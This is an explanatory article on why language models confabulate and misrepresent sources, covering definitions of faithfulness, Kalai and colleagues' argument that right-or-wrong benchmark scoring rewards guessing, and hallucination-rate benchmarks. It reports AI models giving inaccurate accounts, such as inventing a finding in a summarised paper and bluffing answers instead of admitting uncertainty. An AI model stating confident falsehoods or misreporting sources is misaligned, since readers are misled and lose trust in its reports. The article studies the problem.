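# Confabulation in language models: how they misrepresent sources, and how that compares with human communication

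## What confabulation and faithfulness to a source mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent text on almost any subject. Some of that text is false, and some of it attributes things to a document that aren't in it, in the same confident tone as the accurate text. The usual name for such an error is hallucination. Some researchers prefer confabulation, a word from neurology for a confident false statement that fills a gap in memory or knowledge, without intent to deceive.

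Sam Illingworth gives an example in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026). In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with a group in Manchester for people with mental health needs and a group in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and 27% appears nowhere in the paper. Claude also got the year wrong.

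Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his. The summary read like an abstract, and an exact percentage looks as if somebody has checked it. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Illingworth adds that outright invention has become rare in his own use. He used to get references to papers that did not exist and now hardly ever does. His usual complaint today is overclaiming, where the summary of a real source presents a correlation as a cause or an admitted limitation as a key finding.

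### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The software then picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A setting known as the temperature controls how often the pick departs from the most probable token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

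P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the bar means "given". When a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the article and the request are the start of the text, and the summary is the continuation.

No step in this loop compares a finished sentence with the article or with the world. Any checking has to happen while the model calculates the probabilities, in further text it generates before its answer, or through a search tool that a developer has attached. After the words "the study found that poetry boosts memory by", a percentage is likely to come next whether or not the study measured one. The 27% may have arisen this way, but Illingworth does not say whether Claude had the full text of his paper and misreported it, or had only the title and so had no text to report from.

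Developers shape the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, along with how texts are usually written, such as what an abstract sounds like and where a percentage usually goes. In post-training, developers train the model further to behave in certain ways, for instance to follow instructions or decline some requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues point out in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) that developers use such methods partly to reduce misleading output.

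### Faithfulness, factuality and six summaries

Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source it is presented as reporting, and factuality means that it agrees with the world. An output can have either property without the other. For example, if a newspaper article misstates a death toll, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful but not factual, and one that corrects the figure without saying so is factual but not faithful.

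In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied programs that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. They defined a summary as containing a hallucination if any stretch of words in it lacks support in the document. Their definition allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. They wrote that the programs of the time were prone to hallucinate because training rewarded them for matching a reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

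An unfaithful statement either contradicts the source, which is called an intrinsic error, or adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, which is called an extrinsic error. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate both with an article reporting that American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary makes an intrinsic error if it says the regulators rejected the vaccine, and an extrinsic error if it adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions.

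Maynez and colleagues had distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic confabulation slightly differently, by where the material came from. One of their programs produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentions Khan only as a candidate's likely rival. They class this as intrinsic because the program recombined terms from the article, although their only stated objection is that the article does not confirm it. Under the contradiction test, it would be extrinsic. Contradiction is the cleaner test, but comparing counts of the two types across studies can be misleading because studies may classify the same phrase differently.

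An invented passage shows how the classes work in practice:

> Researchers in Leeds randomly assigned 160 adults with chronic back pain to a twelve-week yoga course or a booklet of advice. At twelve weeks, the yoga group reported less pain than the booklet group. After a year, the two groups reported the same level.

| Output | Relation to the passage | Class |
|---|---|---|
| In a Leeds trial, yoga beat a booklet for chronic back pain at twelve weeks, but the advantage had gone after a year. | Everything follows from the passage | Correct summary |
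| In a Leeds trial, yoga beat a booklet for chronic back pain at twelve weeks and was still ahead after a year. | The passage gives a different one-year result | Contradiction: intrinsic error |
| In a Leeds trial, yoga beat a booklet for chronic back pain at twelve weeks but not after a year, and the yoga group took fewer painkillers. | The passage has nothing on painkillers | Unsupported addition: extrinsic error |
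| In a trial in Leeds, in the north of England, yoga beat a booklet for chronic back pain at twelve weeks but not after a year. | The passage does not give the location of Leeds | True addition: extrinsic, but factual |
| Yoga relieves chronic back pain in the short term but not in the long term. | The passage reports one trial, the output a general rule | Overgeneralisation: unfaithful, and extrinsic if one must choose |
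| In a Leeds trial, yoga beat a booklet for chronic back pain at twelve weeks. | Everything follows, but the one-year result is missing | Misleading omission: no error on the usual definition |

The contradiction and the remark about painkillers are easy to classify, but researchers disagree about the true addition. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether a summary may contain correct information from outside the document, though they favoured allowing it. People often add such information. The BBC journalist who summarised the article about Khan gave the year of the mayoral election, 2016, which the article omits, and one of the programs supplied the same year. Source-only checking, which grades a summary solely against its source, would count both as errors. This drawback was small in the 2020 study, since over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. The strict rule also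 protects readers who want to know what a document contains, because even a true addition gives them the wrong idea of its contents.

The overgeneralisation is harder to spot because nearly every word in it has a counterpart in the passage, and no name or number is wrong. But it uses the present tense and leaves out the trial, which turns a result about 160 people into a claim about everyone. Illingworth's correlations that become causes are a similar kind of error, while his 27% is clearly an extrinsic one.

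The definition doesn't cover this omission. Maynez and colleagues look for words in the summary that the source doesn't support, and a missing sentence adds no words to check. A summary could therefore get a perfect faithfulness score and still leave a patient believing that yoga offers lasting relief. Any test built on this definition will miss that kind of misreporting, however careful its graders are.

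Even where the definition applies, people disagree about particular cases. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), the report of a competition to build hallucination detectors, describes hallucination as a matter of degree on which speakers disagree. The best detectors misclassified about one item in six, and did no better than random guessing on the more ambiguous items. Some of these errors are due to weak detectors, but there is no settled answer for a detector to find where the human judges are split.

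### Where the two words come from

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" to name a useful technique. In computer vision, from around 2000, it meant sharpening a low-resolution picture of a face by filling in plausible detail. The word came to mean a fault in research on machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations that were "completely untethered from the source material", and research on summarisation took up the same idea. Both fields always work from a source text, so a hallucination was a failure to be faithful to that text.

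After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users often asked it questions without supplying a document. Its answers then had no source to misrepresent and could be wrong only about the world. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) reviewed definitions of "hallucination" across disciplines and found hardly any outside computer science before ChatGPT's release, and little agreement among those that followed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) says the word now covers a wide range of failures of both faithfulness and factuality. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms under one heading.

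Specialists also use the word "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from an openly uncertain answer, but four said their own work did so. An earlier audit of 103 papers and survey of 171 practitioners, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), found similarly loose usage and a gap between how researchers define the word and what users experience. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore count contradictions of a source, unsupported additions, false answers or even admissions of doubt, and is hard to interpret without knowing which.

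The term "confabulation" was used for human memory errors before it was applied to language models. *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, a history of memory research, recounts that between 1887 and 1891 the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff described a memory disorder related to alcoholism, whose symptoms included the "pseudo-reminiscence". In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which seem to cover a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memory, notes that healthy people can also produce confabulations of embarrassment. People who confabulate believe what they say. For example, *Stranger than Fiction* describes a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for thirty years but sincerely said it had been four months.

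### The dispute over the words

People use "hallucination" mostly because everyone knows the word, but a hallucination is a perception without an object, and a language model has no perceptions. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) likewise argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a model has no senses that could deceive it and that its errors are a matter of "making things up". They recommend "confabulation", while granting that fewer people understand it. De Boer and colleagues, who compare AI errors with psychiatric symptoms, agree about text but make an exception for speech recognition. OpenAI's transcription program Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech, which can fairly be described as hearing words in noise.

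Another objection to the popular term "hallucination" is that it stigmatises people who do hallucinate. Benning (2023) makes this objection in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*. Annette Gerstenberg, whose paper is summarised in the University of Potsdam's notice *Zur kritischen Betrachtung des Begriffs Halluzination* (2025), likewise finds the term misleading and potentially stigmatising. The objection is fair, but it is a weak reason to switch to "confabulation", which is itself a symptom of dementia and brain injury. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) partly answer this in *Confabulation*, where they regard the newer word as more neutral, in part because healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory or retell a story.

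Researchers have given "confabulation" incompatible technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib names the right protein on one run and a closely related one on the next. Kim and colleagues mean nearly the opposite, using it only for errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question.

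The image of a memory gap fits errors a model makes when it answers from training alone and lacks the fact, but it fits poorly when the output contradicts a source in the prompt, because the information was available. Benning asserts that none of these errors comes from misperceiving the prompt, but offers no evidence, and a summary that reverses a result stated in the prompt looks more like misreading than forgetting. "Unfaithful" is the safer word for that kind of error because it describes how the output relates to the source without implying a cause.

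*How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) makes a more radical objection to both words. It argues that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or "bullshit" (a third candidate), even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong comparison. A Los Angeles Review of Books essay, *Why "Hallucination"?*, objects that the word brings perception, intention and consciousness into an already confusing subject. A United Nations University article adds that it shifts blame from the companies that build the models to the models themselves, a problem that replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would not obviously solve.

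Much of this objection holds against treating the metaphor as an explanation, but it has less force against using the word as a label with a stated meaning. De Boer and colleagues accept that a confabulating patient and a language model are alike in their observable behaviour, since both fill gaps with coherent material, and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. One can use the word in that limited sense without supposing that a model has memories to lose. However, the definition rules out an intention to deceive, and we need evidence to establish whether every false statement a model produces meets that condition.

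Do current models confabulate, and when they misreport a source, is the failure different in kind from what people do when they misremember, exaggerate, bluff or lie? The first question has no single answer, because a model can almost stop inventing findings and still overstate real ones. Illingworth reports seeing this change in his own use. The second question is harder, because a difference in kind could lie in the errors, the process that produces them or what the speaker is trying to do. A person and a model could make similar errors but differ greatly in process and aim.

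## Why training leads models to guess

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining produces errors about certain facts even when every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove those errors, but developers compare models on tests that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on four commercial models.

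The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument from incentives and has less evidence behind it. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, so the paper is partly a developer's account of a fault in its own products.

### Generating true statements is harder than recognising them

The theorem compares generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging looks easier, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that would do badly at judging must also do badly at generating, provided it meets a condition called calibration.

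"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many mistakes, so the paper expects real models to make more errors than the theorem requires. It then constructs a test in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely.

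Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the rule misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
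- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. δ is the gap between how often the model generates a text from that group and how often one turns up in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two ways the rule can fail. First, it can classify an error as valid. This happens only when the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. Second, the rule can classify a valid text as invalid. Suppose that 30% of the training distribution lies below the cut-off. Half the test comes from that distribution, so these texts make up 15% of the test. The model must also generate texts from below the cut-off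 30% of the time, give or take δ. Valid texts can account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all the rest must be errors, so the model generates errors at about twice the 15% rate at which the rule misclassifies valid texts in the test.

For example, if a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model spreads its probability evenly, each of the 365 dates gets 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model guessing at random among 365 dates is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

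The argument depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a minimal check on a weather forecaster, which is that it rains about as often as the forecasts predicted on average. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it keeps adjusting the model while there are adjustments that improve its predictions. If the model generated its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up would be one such adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

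### Facts that appear only once

To make a prediction from the theorem, one has to know how often a model will be unable to tell true statements from false ones. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already found a way to estimate the resulting errors for what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same predictions to write whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones.

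The estimate uses a method from Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up afterwards will be missing from that text. The model has no basis for giving those dates, so a calibrated model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The errors need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once, since the model may well have memorised them. Those birthdays are used only to estimate how many are missing.

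Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and may abstain. With sr for the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, and N for the number of examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies). The correction terms matter more than the round 20% suggests. With 100 million birthday examples and perfect calibration, they bring the guaranteed error rate down to 18%. With one million, it is under 8%. The bound also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where that fails.

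The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the birthdays that never appeared in training as if they were chosen at random after training finished. It can do this because nothing in training depends on those dates. No classifier can then do better than a coin toss on them. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. This model's error rate is close to sr, so no argument of this kind could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

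The result needs the unseen facts to be about equally likely. Kalai and Vempala state this as an assumption, and the later version builds it in by choosing each correct answer at random from equally likely options. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical study of the 2024 bound, points out that without the assumption the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually rules nothing out. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but less clearly so for a person's profession, where some answers are much more likely than others.

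According to the theory, pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and the rest need another cause. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, which fits the theory because every capital appears many times in the training data. Invented references are harder to explain. Authors and publishers list a paper in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet made-up references were among the most notorious errors of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala concede that their bound does not explain them. Kalai and colleagues offer a different, plausible explanation, attributing them to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

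Counting letters is a clearer example of an error that comes from a poor model, not a missing fact. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as separate letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word first and counts correctly.

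### Marking that rewards a guess

After pretraining, post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance wherever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 points by answering and zero by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They prove that abstaining never maximises the expected score under right-or-wrong marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

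Taking points off for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, and it should abstain. With a penalty of 1 point the same answer is worth 0.2, and it should go ahead. In general a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, so that penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

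Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, answering "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. Outside school, people learn that making up a birthday soon leads to embarrassment. Developers mostly assess models with exams, so the models are always in what the paper calls "test-taking" mode. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The analogy concerns what the marking rewards, and it doesn't require a model to be aware of bluffing, as a student is.

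Good evidence supports the claim that tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which sets programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. An answer of "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4.

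OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the preprint, illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess.

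| Run | Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| *Nature*, question alone | GPT-5-mini | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| *Nature*, question alone | o4-mini | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% |

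The last two rows are the most informative. When both models had to guess, they did about equally well, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead, so the large difference in errors came almost entirely from how readily each model answered. Anyone choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the model that answered three-quarters of the questions incorrectly.

None of this establishes that the scoring caused o4-mini to guess. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The causal claim is that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so the scores shape the models over time. That is likely enough, but Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each kind of scoring and compare the results. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample, because it abstains on half or more of these questions and OpenAI released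 it while the leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination test would achieve little while hundreds of established tests reward guessing. They want to add a sentence to each question in those tests stating the penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for abstaining, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the test-taker has to infer how the examiner will mark.

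Kalai and colleagues used a case study to examine whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces errors. A model answers the question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026, the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives average scores per question, without and then with the method.

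| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, 1-point penalty | Open, no penalty | Open, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

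The method lowers every model's score under ordinary marking, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. But it raises every score under open rubrics, including at the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points.

The result gives limited support for stating the penalty in the question. With a one-point penalty, the method helps whether or not the question mentions it, so most of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. Stating the scoring rule makes its distinctive difference when there is no penalty, but Kalai and colleagues had to change the method for that case. Because the instruction forbids abstaining, the model picks the better of its two answers, which improves accuracy but no longer involves holding back. They have a better argument for stating the penalty. When a test hides it, a cautious model will win under some penalties and a bold one under others,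 so nobody can say which model is better. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do well in every case by adjusting to it.

The models adjusted only partly. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They were answering many questions on which their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues also concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter to them. A model could learn to abstain when a question includes a penalty but still guess when it doesn't.

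### What it costs to abstain

The theorem shows that a model that closely matches the distribution of its training text must sometimes err on facts it has not seen. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that all language models must state falsehoods, but Kalai and Vempala reject that reading in the paper. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues add the slightly more useful example of a program that has a database of stock answers and a calculator, and declines to answer anything else. The theorem allows for both programs. If the training text usually answers a question and the model never does, the two distributions are far apart, so δ is large and the minimum error rate drops to zero. Post-training can also move a model away from the distribution of its training text.

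OpenAI responds to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by saying that models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that this doesn't require a large model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept that models can abstain but object that they would have to withhold too many right answers. A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Abstention requires discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence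 than wrong ones. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, this probability mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85.

In a simulation, a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Its discrimination, or how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.71. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards, which no published method reaches on questions of this type. GPT-5-mini also lost correct answers by abstaining. When it could choose whether to answer, it made far fewer errors than when told to guess, but it also gave about a quarter fewer right answers, and more than half of the answers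 it did give were still wrong.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer limited memory as one reason why confidence separates facts from falsehoods so poorly. Their explanation doesn't depend on unseen facts or exam marking. They consider a program that stores a list of facts in limited memory and then rates its confidence that a given statement is on the list. Everything off the list counts as false, so the task requires no guessing about the wider world. But plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and ruling them out takes memory. A program that accepts every fact on the list and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for an ε of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%, and no finite amount of memory brings ε to zero.

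Guo and Li prove that, under the standard training objective, the best strategy for a model with limited memory is to give every fact high confidence and some falsehoods exactly the same confidence, rather than to forget some facts or become less certain of all of them. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers. An instruction to abstain when unsure cannot catch such a falsehood, because the model gives it the same confidence as a fact. Limited memory would also explain invented references, which the theory of once-seen facts does not. Kalai and Vempala had mentioned limited memory as a possible cause. However, the proof assumes an idealised setting and applies only to facts without any pattern.

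Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge when they are uncertain, instead of either asserting an answer or declining to give one. "I think it was 1962, but I'm not certain" still gives the reader the answer if it is right, and does less harm if it is wrong. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations, so part of the improvement comes from the definition, but the proposal is sensible, and a person who half remembers a date does much the same. Kalai and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They call their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple" and would like tests to give credit for phrases such as "I would guess". Hedging doesn't help with falsehoods like those Guo and Li describe, in which the model's confidence is high.

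### When the deciding fact is in the prompt

All of these accounts concern facts that a model has to recall from training. When a model summarizes a text, the source is in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" why errors against a given source must occur, since a system could in principle check each sentence against the source and discard the ones that fail. The theory can therefore explain Illingworth's 27% only if Claude had the paper's title without its full text.

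Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search the web, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing if the search finds nothing conclusive. They add that search may not help with errors like the miscounted Ds, where the answer could be found in the question itself.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing knowledge cannot be the whole cause. The researchers wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists equally well, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models from four developers to choose. In the version that supplied only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups. Models made many of the errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A second set of 500 questions needed no specialist knowledge. When asked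 a question of this type, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on this set were 3.6% for Gemini and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking, which outweigh the detail that should decide the answer. They also derive this mathematically, but they assume from the start that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is most of what they needed to explain. Their experiments are more convincing, and show that a model can have every fact it needs and still give the answer that usually goes with the words in the prompt. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary summarising, however, because the questions were built to contain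 a trap.

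## Tests of questions answered from memory

One way to find out how often a model makes things up is to ask it hard factual questions and give it nothing to read. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has done this since November 2025 with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero.

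### What the hallucination rate counts

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. It measures how often a model that doesn't produce the right answer produces a wrong one instead of holding back. This is easy to confuse with the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose two invented models each face 100 questions:

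| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/92 = 13% |
| Model B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 8/80 = 10% | 8/28 = 29% |

Model A's rate is six times Model B's, but a reader who gets an answer from Model A is less than half as likely to be misled as one who gets an answer from Model B.

Real models differ in much the same way. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have got 12% of the questions wrong and left 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21,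 or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be between 51% and 63%.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore gives wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions, about a fifth of Fable 5.2's share. But it also gives fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2, run at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%. Which model is preferable depends on how serious a mistake is. Fable 5.2 scores higher with a penalty of one point per error, but Carbon would score higher with a penalty of four.

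LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%. It has about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it can probably answer few of the questions correctly. Its low rate means that it declined or only partly answered 92% of the questions it didn't get right, which is useful but isn't evidence of knowledge.

The first results, a year earlier, were much worse, with all but three models giving more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis reported as both 26% and 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The hallucination rate of Google's models therefore fell from roughly 80% or more to 4% in about a year.

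In between, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. The hallucination rate should have changed less, because it excludes questions that a model answers correctly, and the fall in Google's rate is too large for the new version to explain. Memorising the published part of the test doesn't seem to explain the fall either, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

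Among Anthropic's models, by contrast, the hallucination rate rose while the share of wrong answers fell. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first net-score ranking with a score just above zero and a hallucination rate of 48%, which implies that it got about a third of the questions right, got a third wrong and declined to answer the rest. Fable 5.2 got only 12% wrong on a harder set of questions, a drop of more than half, but its hallucination rate is higher because abstentions fell by a larger proportion. Judged by that rate alone, Anthropic's models would seem to have become less reliable.

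### Long answers with citations

A model that declines a hard quiz question may still invent details in a long explanation. How often it does so depends heavily on the subject. On LongFact, an older test built on well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made errors in about 1% of their claims, even without web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to be harder, and GPT-5's average rate on it was 72%.

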